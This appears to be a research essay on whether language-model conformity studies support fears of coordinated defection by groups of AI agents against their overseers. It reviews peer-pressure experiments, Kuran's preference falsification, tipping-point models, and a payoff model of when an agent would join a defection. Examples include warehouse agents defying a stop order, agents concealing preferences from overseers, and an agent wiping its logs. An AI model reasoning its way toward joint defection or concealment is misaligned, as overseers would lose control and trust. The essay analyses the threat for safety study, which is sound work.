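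How much the wording matters also depends on what the researcher measures. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models ten prompts for creative tasks, 100 times each. Differences between prompts accounted for 36 per cent of the variation in how original the answers were, nearly as much as differences between models (41 per cent). They accounted for only 4 per cent of the variation in how many ideas the models produced. These figures are for creative tasks and do not carry over to conformity.

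Two recent studies measured very different rates of conformity. Hu and Qu's models abandoned 57.4 per cent of their correct answers when six numbered persons gave a wrong one, whereas seven unlabelled participants changed only 13.3 per cent in the study by Soffer and colleagues. Both studies tested small open models, though Soffer and colleagues also included larger ones. Hu and Qu had the group give the wrong answer each model was most likely to choose, showed the model its earlier answer before asking again, and counted a change to any wrong answer. Soffer and colleagues counted only changes to the group's answer. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap, and a single figure for how much language models conform would hide them all.

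### Human experts, friends and other models

If naming a speaker really does add to the effect, the amount it adds should depend on who the speaker is. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models yes-or-no questions with a sentence such as "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO." In other versions, the nine were friends or other language models. The stated answer was wrong half the time.

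On questions about a short passage, the models followed nine experts to a wrong answer in 36.5 per cent of cases and nine other language models in 16.0 per cent. Friends had about as much influence as the language models. Without any advice, the models already got 10 to 12 per cent of the questions wrong, so the nine language models added only about 4 to 6 percentage points and the experts about 25. The smaller increase is the relevant one for coordinated defection, where the influence would come from other AI agents.

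Bajaj and Tiganj also set one human against one language model. When models changed their answer on the passage questions, they moved towards a human expert 91 per cent of the time but towards a friend only 40 per cent. Soffer and colleagues likewise found that AI majorities had more influence than majorities of ordinary human participants, so expertise appears to matter more than being human. In Hu and Qu's tests, a retrieved reference had about as much influence as a panel of professors.

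These results suggest that models use the speaker mainly as a clue to whether the answer is right. The effect of the colour labels used by Soffer and colleagues is harder to explain this way, because colour is unrelated to reliability. Averaged over groups defined by colour, by AI or human status, and by model family, the conformity rate was 16.7 per cent when the majority came from the model's own group. It rose to 21.4 per cent when a single member of the other group gave the right answer. Neither repetition nor a sensible weighing of evidence would predict that hearing a correct answer makes models more likely to choose the wrong one. This is the best evidence that models respond to who is speaking, although most of these group effects disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

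Measuring how much weight models give to others' opinions can run into the problem that Gui and Toubia describe. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave nine models a private clue and the verdicts of one to three advisers, and stated how accurate each source was. In a legal task, where every source was 55 per cent accurate, the models gave the advisers more than 1.5 times the weight justified by probability theory and gave their own clue too little. In a medical task (67 per cent) and an investment task (70 per cent), they gave all sources too little weight. The paper attributes the difference to uncertainty. But each level of accuracy was paired with a different scenario, so the legal setting could also have produced the difference, for example by prompting deference to legal experts.

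### Models that know the experiment

Many textbooks and articles describe Asch's experiment, usually with its result, so the training text of language models very probably includes it. A model that recognises the set-up may give the answer it has learned to associate with Asch's subjects, or it may recognise the trick and give the right answer. Because recognition could raise or lower the conformity rate, a rate close to the one Asch found does not show that the same process produced it as in his subjects.

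The risk that models are acting out a known result is greatest for close copies of the original experiment, such as the text version of the line task used by Soffer and colleagues. It is probably smaller for the exam questions and incomplete sentences in other studies, though a row of participants who all give the same odd answer may be enough for a model to recognize the experiment. Researchers can check by running the task once with the experiment named in the instructions and once as a routine exercise. They can also replace the lines with invented material that no textbook contains. If models conform only when the prompt names the experiment, they are probably acting out the known result.

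Recognition of Asch's experiment does not easily explain the effect that remains when the prompt contains no speakers. Six anonymous lines do not much resemble that experiment because they contain no group, and a corrupted log does not much resemble it either. Hu and Qu use a similar argument to play down the possibility that their models behaved as they did because they noticed a test. Recognition may still explain some of the smaller additional effect that appears when the prompt includes peers.

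### Repeated text among real agents

An effect that depends on the prompt can still matter in practice, because agents in real use also receive one another's messages as text, often in shared logs or summaries that do not make clear who wrote what. Suppose one agent records by mistake that a safety check has passed, and five others copy the line into their reports. A seventh agent then reads six matching statements that all come from one error. If it behaves like Hu and Qu's models, it may drop its own correct finding, whether or not it treats the other six as agents. Hu and Qu make this argument and warn against counting agreement as independent confirmation. But they tested single models, so how far such an error would spread through a group of agents working together is still unmeasured.

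The reply is good, and it divides premise 1 into two claims. The first is that agents change their behaviour because of text that other agents produced. The floor supports this claim, since text from another agent would presumably have at least as much effect as text with no stated source. The second is that agents respond to other agents as agents, whose choices they take into account. Only the increment above the floor could support this claim, and in Hu and Qu's tests the increment was small for experts and inconsistent for ordinary peers.

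In coordinated defection, each system acts partly on what it expects the others to do. An error, or even a harmful instruction, can spread from agent to agent without such expectations if each agent responds only to the content it receives. That could be just as dangerous, but it calls for different safeguards. Tracing each statement to its origin might do a lot to stop the spread, but hiding the agents' names from one another would do little. Cutting the agents' communication channels would stop both kinds of behaviour, so an experiment could not distinguish them that way. A better test would deliver the same content from a source that is not an agent, such as an unsigned log. If the agents acted in the same way, their behaviour would not depend on expectations about one another.

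### What a conformity study should report

Hu and Qu recommend reporting four figures: how often the model changes its answer when simply asked again, how often it does so when an assertion has no speaker (the speaker-free floor), how often it does so when the source is named, and the difference between the last two. A study that varies the number of peers should also include a version that repeats the answer without adding speakers. A correct assertion is worth testing too, given the results when Hu and Qu's unattributed lines agreed with the model.

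Experiments need to balance the order and labels of the options and test more than one wording. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh propose that researchers list the prompts they could reasonably have used, run them all, and report how much of the variation comes from each choice, such as the model, the persona or the framing. They developed this method for language models that stand in for survey respondents, but it would suit conformity experiments equally well. An increment that appears under only one wording would be weak support for premise 1.

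For questions about AI peers in particular, the most informative comparison is between identical text attributed to other AI agents, to people and to an impersonal source such as a database. Studies that stay close to Asch's design should also report results with and without the experiment's name in the prompt.

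## Deference, public conformity and strategic coordination

Agents can do the same thing for very different reasons, so whatever makes a model follow its peers in an experiment would not necessarily also drive joint defection, contrary to premise 2.

Suppose twenty AI agents run a company's warehouses, and the company orders all of them to stop work. One agent sees that five others have kept working, and it does the same. It may have concluded that the company withdrew the order and that the others heard first, which would be informational conformity. It may have wanted to stay in good standing with the others, which would be normative conformity. It may have wanted to keep working from the start but hidden this until it saw others doing so, which would be the release of a concealed preference. Or it may have judged that the company could not deal with many disobedient agents at once, and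 joined because it expected enough of the others to keep working, which would be strategic coordination.

| | The agent must want | It must believe | It must be able to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational conformity | the right answer or action | that the others may know better | read what the others say or do |
| Normative conformity | approval, or to avoid disapproval | that the others will see and judge its choice | tell public choices from private ones |
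| Release of a concealed preference | something it has reason to hide | that enough others now show the same preference | keep a preference over time and hide it |
| Strategic coordination | a goal that joint action would serve | that enough others will act too | predict the others and weigh its own gain and loss |

Informational conformity and carrying out another agent's instruction without question are both forms of deference. An agent that defers would probably stop work once the company confirmed the order. An agent that wants approval might stop work if the others could not see its choice. Neither confirming the order nor hiding the choice would do much about an agent that expects to win. The lower rows of the table also demand more of the agent, and a model that only names an option in a single reply has shown little more than that it can read what others say.

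### Informational and normative influence in people

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) separated the informational and normative influences that Asch's experiment had mixed. Deutsch and Gerard point out that a trusted measuring instrument can change people's minds about the length of a line, but that this is hardly normative influence. The corrupted log that swayed Hu and Qu's models is similar, since there is no approval to gain or lose from a log.

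Deutsch and Gerard ran versions of the line task with 101 students. Some sat in a room with three confederates and answered aloud. Others sat behind partitions and pressed buttons, while lights showed them what they took to be the answers of three other people. The group was wrong on 24 trials. Students who had not written down their own answers beforehand followed the group on an average of 7.08 of these trials when face to face and 5.92 when anonymous. This gap may understate the effect of anonymity, because many of the anonymous students did not realise that nobody could identify their answers. The anonymous students still made more errors than people do alone, and Deutsch and Gerard attributed these errors to informational influence.

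Some normative influence remained even when answers were anonymous, however. In another version, the researchers again put students behind partitions, but told them that they belonged to a group and that the five most accurate of twenty groups would win theatre tickets. Average errors rose to 12.47, although every error hurt the group's chances. Seven of the 15 students mentioned feeling an obligation to the others, which nobody did in the ordinary anonymous version. A sense of membership can therefore create pressure even when nobody is watching, and comparing public with private answers would not detect this pressure.

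People were much less likely to conform if they wrote down an answer before hearing the group. When they signed their answer sheets and knew the experimenter would collect them, errors fell to 2.52 in the face-to-face condition and 1.38 in the anonymous condition. Hu and Qu's models could also see their first answers, yet they abandoned two thirds of the correct ones. This difference is a reason to doubt that similar conformity rates in people and models have similar causes.

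*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* uses the term "normative-like" when models give advisers more weight than the evidence justifies. When the advice and the model's private clue exactly cancelled out, the models sided with their own clue 61 per cent of the time in the investment task, 54 per cent in the medical task and 40 per cent in the legal task. But the experiment never varied whether the advisers would see or judge the answer, so the results could reflect too much trust in the advisers, which is informational rather than normative influence.

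The paper leaves open whether the models merely imitate human writing or conform strategically because training rewarded agreeable answers. Such a strategy would aim to please the people who rate a model's answers, so it would give the model no reason to join its peers against them.

### Kuran's concealed preferences

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, argues that people who dislike a government hide their dislike as long as the opposition looks weak, so nobody knows how many of them there are. He uses this to explain why the French Revolution of 1789, the Russian Revolution of February 1917 and the Iranian Revolution of 1978–79 surprised almost everyone. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the Iranian opposition from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive.

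In his model, a person's private preference x runs from 0 (the government's position) to 1 (the opposition's). It is the position that the person would take in a secret ballot. In public, the person supports one side or the other and compares

value of supporting the government = f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

value of supporting the opposition = F(S) + N(x),

where S is the share of people expected to support the opposition publicly. The functions f and F stand for what each side's supporters receive, such as company and social support, and both grow with the side's share. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which is greatest when the public position matches the private one.

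Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side's reward equals its share of public support, that S is the opposition's share, and that complete honesty is worth 0.5. Someone who privately backs the opposition (x = 1) gets S + 0.5 for saying so and 1 − S for feigning loyalty, so they will openly support the opposition once S passes 25 per cent. Someone who privately backs the government (x = 0) will also change sides, but only once S passes 75 per cent, and they will then be falsifying their preference by feigning support for the opposition. Joining late therefore reveals little about what a person privately wants, and the same would apply to AI agents that joined a defection late.

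If neither person valued honesty, both would switch at 50 per cent. Kuran attributes this simpler view to Gordon Tullock, an earlier theorist of revolution. It describes normative conformity in which private preferences play no part. To detect concealed preferences, a researcher therefore has to know what each agent preferred beforehand and check whether those with the strongest private dissent switch first.

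Kuran deliberately leaves out whatever a person would gain from a change of government, because one person's support hardly affects the result. His revolutionaries look at how many others support the revolt to judge what is safe and rewarding to say. They are not coordinating strategically, since they would behave the same way if the revolt changed nothing they cared about. That simplification suits one citizen among millions better than one of twenty agents in charge of a company's warehouses, where a single agent might decide the outcome. Rasmusen (1998), reviewing Kuran's later book on the theory, describes a person who can weigh reputation, honesty and the effect on the outcome.

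### A model of the decision to join

Strategic coordination puts the outcome at the centre. Suppose an agent gains G if it joins a defection that succeeds, loses L if it joins one that fails, and gets 0 if it complies. Let p be its probability that enough others will join. Its expected payoff from joining is pG − (1 − p)L, which is above zero when

p > L / (G + L).

With G = 4 and L = 16, the cut-off is 16/20, or 0.8, so the agent joins only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that enough others will. If L falls to 1, the cut-off falls to 1/5, or 0.2. The agent may then join an attempt it thinks will probably fail, even though it gains no more from success than before. A crisis could lower L if overseers became too busy to shut down the agents that failed.

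Political scientists and economists use similar components in their models of revolt. In an example by Lohmann, a regime falls if at least K of N people take part, and the payoff from living under the existing regime is set to zero. Baker (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, estimates a model of coups that separates how feasible an overthrow looks from how desirable it is, much as we separate p from G and L here.

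In the model, an agent that complies gets nothing even if the others succeed. If it would benefit from their success anyway, G shrinks to the extra it gains by taking part, and the cut-off rises. Even an agent that would benefit from success may then prefer to let others take the risk.

### Why a rising curve cannot settle the question

A purely deferring agent ignores G and L and responds only to the share of peers joining. In the next table, its probability of joining equals that share. Five peers have each announced whether they will join, G is 4 throughout, and the values of p are invented.

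| Peers joining | Strategic agent's p | Strategic agent, L = 16 | Strategic agent, L = 1 | Deferring agent, either L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | complies | complies | 0% |
| 1 | 0.25 | complies | joins | 20% |
| 2 | 0.45 | complies | joins | 40% |
| 3 | 0.65 | complies | joins | 60% |
| 4 | 0.85 | joins | joins | 80% |
| 5 | 0.95 | joins | joins | 100% |

More peers make both kinds of agent more likely to join. A strategic agent switches all at once, while a deferring agent's probability rises gradually, but this difference can disappear when researchers average over many questions or models, as they usually do. For example, five strategic agents that face different losses might have cut-offs of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. None of them joins when no peers join, and one more joins with each additional peer until all five have joined. Their average is 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per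 cent, which is identical to the deferring agent's column. A deferring agent could also switch suddenly if it follows the majority.

An experiment that varies only the number of peers therefore cannot distinguish deference from strategy, however many trials it has. Varying L while keeping the peers' messages the same separates the two. In the row with two peers, lowering L from 16 to 1 makes the strategic agent join but leaves the deferring agent at 40 per cent.

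A response to L does not quite prove that an agent is strategic, because an agent that merely avoids penalties would also respond, even if it could succeed alone. A strategic agent's response to L depends on p. It joins at either value of L if five peers are joining, and complies at either value if none are. The prompt would also have to make clear that only this agent's loss had changed. If the others' losses fell too, a strategic agent should expect more of them to join, so p would rise as L fell.

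People respond to stakes in group tasks. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) notes that, in experiments where a group has to reach a joint target to avoid a shared disaster, human groups succeed mostly when the risk is high. The conformity experiments on language models described so far did not vary what the model stood to lose, so they can't show whether models respond to stakes too.

### Language models in games with payoffs

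Some experiments with explicit payoffs suggest that models respond to more than what their peers say. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), four models played 320 games based on conflict between states. When the models were told that the game would last exactly ten periods, every game ended in war. Across the models, a known ending raised the probability of war by 35 percentage points, and allowing communication lowered it by 22.5 points. A known ending changes the incentives without adding any message from a peer, so deference to peers does not explain its effect. However, the argument that cooperation unravels before a known last round is standard in game theory textbooks, and the models may have been repeating it.

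The Stag Hunt is the closest match to the payoff model. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on this game, in groups of up to five copies of the same model. A player who chose stag received 4 if enough players chose it and 0 otherwise, while a player who chose hare always received 2. Relative to the safe option, G = 2 and L = 2, so a strategic player should choose stag when p is at least 0.5. In a group of five that needs three stags, this requires an average chance of at least 39 per cent that each other player will choose stag.

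The players spoke in turn and saw earlier choices, some of which Liu and colleagues had secretly reversed. Players tended to choose stag more when more of the visible choices were stag. Three rules that compared estimates from those choices with the payoff cut-off predicted the players' decisions about equally well. Because the payoffs never changed, we cannot tell from these results whether players were acting strategically or simply following others once enough of them had chosen stag. Liu and colleagues say that the rules' accurate predictions do not show that the models hold beliefs corresponding to those estimates.

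One result fits neither account well. When the researchers reversed four players' choices in groups of five that needed three stags, the players' original choices would still have reached the target 78 per cent of the time. A player that copied the visible choices or calculated p from them would have seen mostly hare and chosen hare too. The games lasted at most four rounds, so early speakers had little information, and the models may have been inclined to cooperate from the start.

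To coordinate strategically, agents also need a way to predict what the others will do. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), groups made up of four model families never coordinated in a Stag Hunt without communication. When the agents could send one-word messages, they quickly settled on "stag", which appeared in over 70 per cent of the cooperative messages. The rules of these games openly rewarded cooperation, whereas agents planning to defy their overseers would have to signal their willingness to cooperate without being noticed, which is harder.

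### The fruit vote

The most direct test of normative conformity in language models is in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, by Mikako Bito and colleagues at the University of Tokyo. Their prompt puts the model in a meeting with 19 other people, who will decide by majority vote whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. It gives the model a preference for one fruit and states that a few of the other participants, asked informally, all favour the other. The model then casts one vote. Neither fruit is the correct answer, so the model has less reason than on an exam question to treat the others' preferences as evidence (informational influence).

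Bito and colleagues changed one sentence of the prompt to make the ballot named or anonymous, saying either that everyone would see how each member voted or that the ballot was secret. They ran each combination of condition and number of peers 120 times. They measured the share of votes that went to the peers' fruit, averaged over prompts with the fruits swapped. They then used the named ballot to test two other sources of social pressure, a performance review and a continuing relationship with the peers. In another comparison, they tested informational influence by telling the model that the peers had seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting.

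| What the prompt adds | Models that followed the peers more | Models with no clear increase |
|---|---|---|
| a named ballot instead of a secret one | 4 of 6 | GPT-5.1, Llama-3.1-8B |
| the vote counts in a performance review | 5 of 6 | Llama-3.1-8B |
| the peers are regular colleagues | 4 of 6 | Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B |
| the peers have seen the room | 5 of 6 | Llama-3.1-8B |

The other three models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5.1 hardly responded to the named ballot but responded strongly to the performance review. Llama-3.1-70B already voted with its peers every time under the named ballot, so the added conditions could raise its rate little, if at all. The paper still counts it among the five models affected by the review.

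Llama-3.1-8B did not respond to any of the four changes. Yet in Hu and Qu's tests, a Llama model of the same version and size abandoned more than two thirds of its correct answers after six unattributed lines. A model can evidently look very conformist in one test and independent in another, so it is risky to treat either result as evidence of a general disposition.

The 120 runs also provide less evidence than 120 independent tests would. For five of the models, Bito and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how much a model's replies vary, to 0 or 0.1. Repeating a prompt at these settings produces nearly the same answer, so the repetitions provide little evidence about how the results would change with another topic or wording.

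Even so, the named ballot is good evidence for normative conformity as a pattern of behaviour. A single sentence about who would see the vote changed four models' votes while the peers' opinions stayed the same. A model that treated those opinions only as evidence would have had no reason to respond to that sentence.

The performance review comes closest to the test the payoff model requires, because it changes the consequences for the AI model and leaves the peers' messages alone. But those consequences depend on how others rate the vote, not on whether enough others join, and the AI model is not told whether agreement or independence would earn the better rating. A strategic agent that cared only about the fruit would ignore its peers, because in a majority vote between two options, voting against the one it prefers can never help that option win. Any AI model that voted with its peers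 against the fruit it had been told it preferred was therefore not coordinating to get that fruit.

Bito and colleagues also recorded Llama-3.1-70B's activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, just before it began its answer. At each layer, or stage of processing, they subtracted the activations for the anonymous ballot from those for the named one, and did the same for peers who had seen the room and peers who had not. They compared the two differences by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The similarity was below zero up to about layer 25 and rose sharply in the last five layers, where the model prepares its output.

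The paper suggests that the two kinds of conformity may be represented differently inside the model. That is possible, but the compared prompts also contain sentences on different subjects, one about ballots and the other about wall colours. That difference in subject might push the activations in different directions whether or not the model conformed. A better comparison would test whether the same difference in activations appears across many wordings and whether altering it changes the model's vote. The paper describes its analysis as ongoing.

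### A preference typed into the prompt

In the fruit vote, the experimenters gave models a preference by typing "Your current private preference is: Apple" into the prompt, and some of those models then voted publicly for a banana. This shows that a model can vote against a preference it has been assigned, and that several models do so more often when others will see the vote. The behavior resembles preference falsification, but the test does not show that any model hides a preference of its own.

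Kuran defines a person's private preference as whatever they would choose in a secret ballot. If a model votes for the banana even when the ballot is secret, then by that definition its private preference is for the banana, even if the prompt states a different one. The prompt's statement would be one more piece of text that the model weighs against what its peers said.

A real test would start with a preference that came from the model's training. Researchers would need to identify it in many private trials, with different wordings, before introducing any peers. They would then check whether the model hides the preference in public and shows it again when peers begin to show it. The fruit vote tests only whether the model hides a preference. Its secret ballot is secret only within the story, because the experimenter reads every vote. A model that hides something from its overseers, as the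 threat model supposes, might hide it there too.

Nearly all agents comply before a defection begins, so normative conformity of the kind found in the fruit vote would at first help to keep a dissenting agent compliant. It would favour defection only after many others had defected, or if the agent cared mainly about the approval of the few defectors.

### A few initiators and many followers

A defender of premise 2 can reply that most agents in a harmful joint action need no strategy. In the warehouse example, suppose three agents carry on for reasons of their own and tell the other seventeen that the company has cancelled its order. If the seventeen believe them, the company loses control of all its warehouses, even though most of the agents were trying to do the right thing. On this view, conformity experiments measure the disposition that matters most, because most of the group are followers.

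This reply is right that harm does not require every agent to be strategic, but it holds only if the followers conform in two ways. They must defer about actions with serious consequences, whereas the experiments so far have mostly tested answers to questions. They must also give the initiators more weight than everyone else. If three of an agent's nineteen peers carried on, an agent that joined them with a probability equal to their share would do so only 16 per cent of the time, and one that followed the majority would stop work as ordered.

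The initiators could overcome this if the followers saw few messages from anyone else, or if the initiators had unusual standing. Bito and colleagues found some evidence that standing matters. When the prompt included an invented history of past meetings in which others had endorsed a particular speaker, four of the six models became more likely to vote with that speaker. In another test, the prompt gave a new speaker the same shirt colour as the influential one. Three models followed the new speaker more, one followed the speaker less and two showed no change. An initiator with a good record might therefore have more influence than an ordinary agent, though nobody has tested this against an opposing order from an overseer. How far a few initiators could then sway a whole group depends on how each agent's switch affects the next agent.

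Deferring followers would also be easier to win back. The company could tell the seventeen that its order still stands, and agents that defer to others would have good reason to believe the people in charge. In Bajaj and Tiganj's tests, models that changed their answers mostly sided with a human expert over another language model. Strategic agents would use the same announcement to judge how determined the company was and whether they could still succeed.

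The company's correction might come too late if the followers' actions could not be undone. *Collective Behavior with Endogenous Thresholds* gives the example of villagers who decide one after another whether to stone a supposed witch. Villagers who hold back can still throw a stone later, but a thrown stone cannot be taken back, so the holdouts are more likely to follow the throwers than the other way round, and extremists can take control of the group. Similarly, an agent that has wiped its logs cannot undo what it did. The initiators' argument is strongest for irreversible actions like this, when followers hear mainly from the initiators and overseers cannot reach them in time.

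Following an initiator also does not prove that an agent defers. Granovetter (1978) derives a person's threshold for joining a riot from what they stand to gain by rioting and lose if arrested, so his followers are weighing consequences. In a 2010 model by Bueno de Mesquita, a small revolutionary vanguard commits public violence before the rest of the population decides whether to rise. The violence affects them only through the information it conveys. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (2025) describes it as a costly signal that the regime is vulnerable. In the terms used here, the vanguard raises p, and people who join are making a strategic choice. An agent that joins after seeing others defy an overseer unpunished could be doing the same.

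The argument also doesn't explain who starts, or why. Granovetter's instigators have a threshold of zero, so they riot even if nobody else does, and Kuran's model assumes a committed opposition whose position never changes. Both theories explain how action spreads once such people exist. In a conformity experiment, the experimenter scripts this role. Even when agents recruit one another, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, one of them has to start the recruiting.

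In a group of real AI agents, the first to act might have acquired harmful goals in training, as Christiano fears. It might also be following instructions that an attacker slipped into its input, or have misread an order. Conformity experiments could help estimate how far the behavior would spread in each case. Tests of single agents, with no peers present, are the way to find out how often such initiators arise.

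## From one agent's response to a whole group's switch

A few defiant agents become much more dangerous if each agent that joins them makes others more likely to join. Premise 3 is that individual responses add up in this way and make whole groups switch abruptly. Granovetter used an imaginary crowd to show that whether this happens depends on more than how strongly the average agent responds.

### Granovetter's crowd

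A hundred people stand in a square. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all hundred are rioting.

If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, someone would still break a window, but nobody would be willing to be the second rioter, so the riot would stop at one person. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51, so knowing it would not help anyone predict which crowd will riot. The second crowd is still close to a full riot, because if one outsider joined in, both people with threshold 2 would follow, and then everyone else.

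Language models often respond with some randomness, so a probability describes them better than a fixed threshold. Let x be the share of a group that holds some option, and f(x) the chance that an agent adopts it when it sees that share. If agents choose one at a time, x tends to rise when f(x) is greater than x and to fall when f(x) is smaller. The group settles where

f(x) = x.

Some of these points are stable and others are not. Suppose agents adopt an option 20 per cent of the time when 30 per cent of the group holds it, 50 per cent of the time when half do, and 80 per cent of the time when 70 per cent do. Support that starts at 30 per cent will shrink and support that starts at 70 per cent will grow, so an even split is a tipping point. f is steep there, so a small rise in x raises f(x) by more than the same amount. A point where f is shallow is stable because a small rise in x dies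 away.

Strong conformity does not guarantee a tipping point. If each agent's chance of joining equals the share that has already joined, then f(x) = x for every x. A large group then has no tendency to move either way and only drifts by chance.

### Response curves from single agents

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert measured curves of this kind in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025). They put 45 yes-or-no questions about green energy, mandatory vaccination and responsible AI to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The prompt gave the model a previous answer, reported what percentage of its ten peers had answered the opposite, and asked for a final answer. They repeated each combination 30 times.

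As more peers disagreed, the chance that a model changed its answer followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off close to certainty. Gemini typically needed more than 70 per cent of its peers to disagree before it changed its answer in half the trials. GPT-4o-mini, which was tested on fewer questions, needed only 40 to 50 per cent. The threshold also depended on the direction of the change. On questions about attitudes to green energy, Gemini switched from yes to no half the time when 63 per cent of its peers disagreed, but needed 93 per cent to switch from no to yes as often.

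They then connected 100 Gemini agents in ten different networks and asked whether the agents felt positive about green energy because of its financial benefits. When 80 agents began with no and 20 with yes, every run ended in agreement. When 80 began with yes and 20 with no, no run in the fully connected network reached agreement. The single-agent curves can explain this result. On this question, agents switched from yes to no half the time at 55 per cent opposition, but from no to yes half the time only at 95 per cent. The 20 agents that said no faced about 80 per cent opposition and the 80 that said yes faced about 20 per cent, so neither group faced enough opposition to switch. Yet in a network where agents saw only their immediate neighbours, every run ended in agreement, perhaps because some agents faced much stronger opposition than others. The pattern of connections can therefore determine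 whether a group agrees, even if each agent's curve stays the same.

Averaging over many questions can hide a tipping point. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports that, across 23 models, one wrong peer reversed 11.2 per cent of correct answers on a general knowledge test and four unanimous peers reversed 22.8 per cent. If f were 22.8 per cent for a unanimous group, no wrong answer could last, because most agents would abandon it at their next turn. But a model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt will either always switch on a given question or never switch. A wrong consensus could last on the questions where it always switches. Conformity rates from single-agent tests are therefore a poor guide to what a group would do on any particular question.

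### Agreement on arbitrary options

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) tested whether groups of agents would agree when they had no reason to prefer either option. The researchers used ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. Each agent saw a list of all its "friends" and the opinion each supported, k or z, then named the one it wanted to support. Groups started evenly divided, and each agent chose about ten times. The researchers kept swapping the two letters at random so that a model's bias toward one letter could not produce agreement by itself.

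In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. Except for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the models' response curves approximately followed one formula:

f = ½[1 + tanh(βm)], where m = 2x − 1.

Here m is the option's lead, which is 0 when the group is evenly split and 1 when everyone holds the option. The function tanh is S-shaped and runs from −1 to 1. β, which the researchers call the majority force, is the slope of f at an even split. The group stays divided if β is below 1, but above 1 the even split becomes a tipping point and one side gains a lasting lead. Full agreement requires a larger β, because in a big group a few agents will usually stray. The researchers estimate that β must exceed half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

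For most models, β fell as the group grew, so each had a size beyond which full agreement became very unlikely. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest size tested. A later version of the paper, *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (*Science Advances*, 2026), also puts the limit for advanced models above 1,000 agents.

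Unlike these experiments, *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) rewarded agreement. In most of its tests, 24 agents met in random pairs, and each named a letter. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could see its last five meetings but did not know that it belonged to a larger group. Populations of all four models settled on a single letter, three of them within 15 rounds. Llama-3.1-70B agents nearly always kept their letter after a first match and changed it after a first mismatch.

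The researchers then took populations that had settled on one of two letters and added committed agents that always named the other. Everyone adopted the new letter if the committed agents exceeded a critical share of the population, and otherwise the population ended up mixed. The critical share ranged from 2 per cent for Llama-3-70B, or about one agent in 48, to 67 per cent for Llama-2-70b. It also depended on which letter the population had settled on, and Llama-3.1-70B populations abandoned their weaker letter without any committed agents. A similar experiment with people found a critical share of about 25 per cent, but these results give no reason to expect one typical figure for AI agents.

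The effect of group size also varies. *Indirect tipping* (2026) found that, in populations of 100 to 10,000 agents, the outcome became more predictable as the population grew, and the critical share approached the value calculated for a very large population. The number of agents at which group behaviour changes depends on the model and on what the agents are deciding, according to the City St George's university news page *More different when AI agents work together, study suggests*.

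These experiments support premise 3 for arbitrary choices. Coordinated defection, however, would require agents to abandon an option that most of them presumably preferred at first.

### Groups held against their own preference

The May 2026 study by De Marzo and colleagues included such preferences. It used nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, and it added a bias h to the formula:

f = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))].

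A positive h means that the agents lean towards the first opinion, A. Suppose, with invented figures, that β = 2 and h = 0.1. An agent that sees an even split then chooses A about 60 per cent of the time. If more than about 40 per cent of a large group starts with A, nearly everyone will end up choosing A. If fewer do, the group will settle with more than 96 per cent on B. Every agent still leans towards A, but most keep choosing B because they see almost all the others choosing it. If the preference for A is strong enough, the group can no longer settle on B. With β = 2, that happens once agents that see an even split choose A at least about 74 per cent of the time.

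For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs had values of β and h that would allow a group to remain on the side it did not prefer. The figure was about 60 per cent for a Gemini model and 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini. The researchers tested this by starting groups with 95 per cent of the agents on the side they did not prefer, and the formula correctly predicted which pairs would keep the group there and which would let it return. For example, Gemma groups that started evenly divided chose "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification", but groups that started almost entirely on the other side stayed there. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", Gemma groups always moved to renewable energy.

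De Marzo and colleagues also added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion. On the gender question, 35 of them made a group of 50 ordinary agents switch opinion, and the group kept its new opinion after the stubborn agents were removed. This dependence on the group's history is called hysteresis, and it occurred even though the agents had no memory. On the choice between renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. In the invented example, the study's formula implies that about 15 stubborn agents would be needed to move 50 others from A to B, but only about 6 to move them back.

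The curve stayed S-shaped under four changes to the prompt's introduction, though the wording moved some pairs into or out of the range where groups can get stuck. Every version attributed the opinions to other agents or participants, so it is still unknown how much of the curve would remain if the prompt repeated an opinion 49 times without attributing it to anyone. This is as much a problem here as it is for premise 1.

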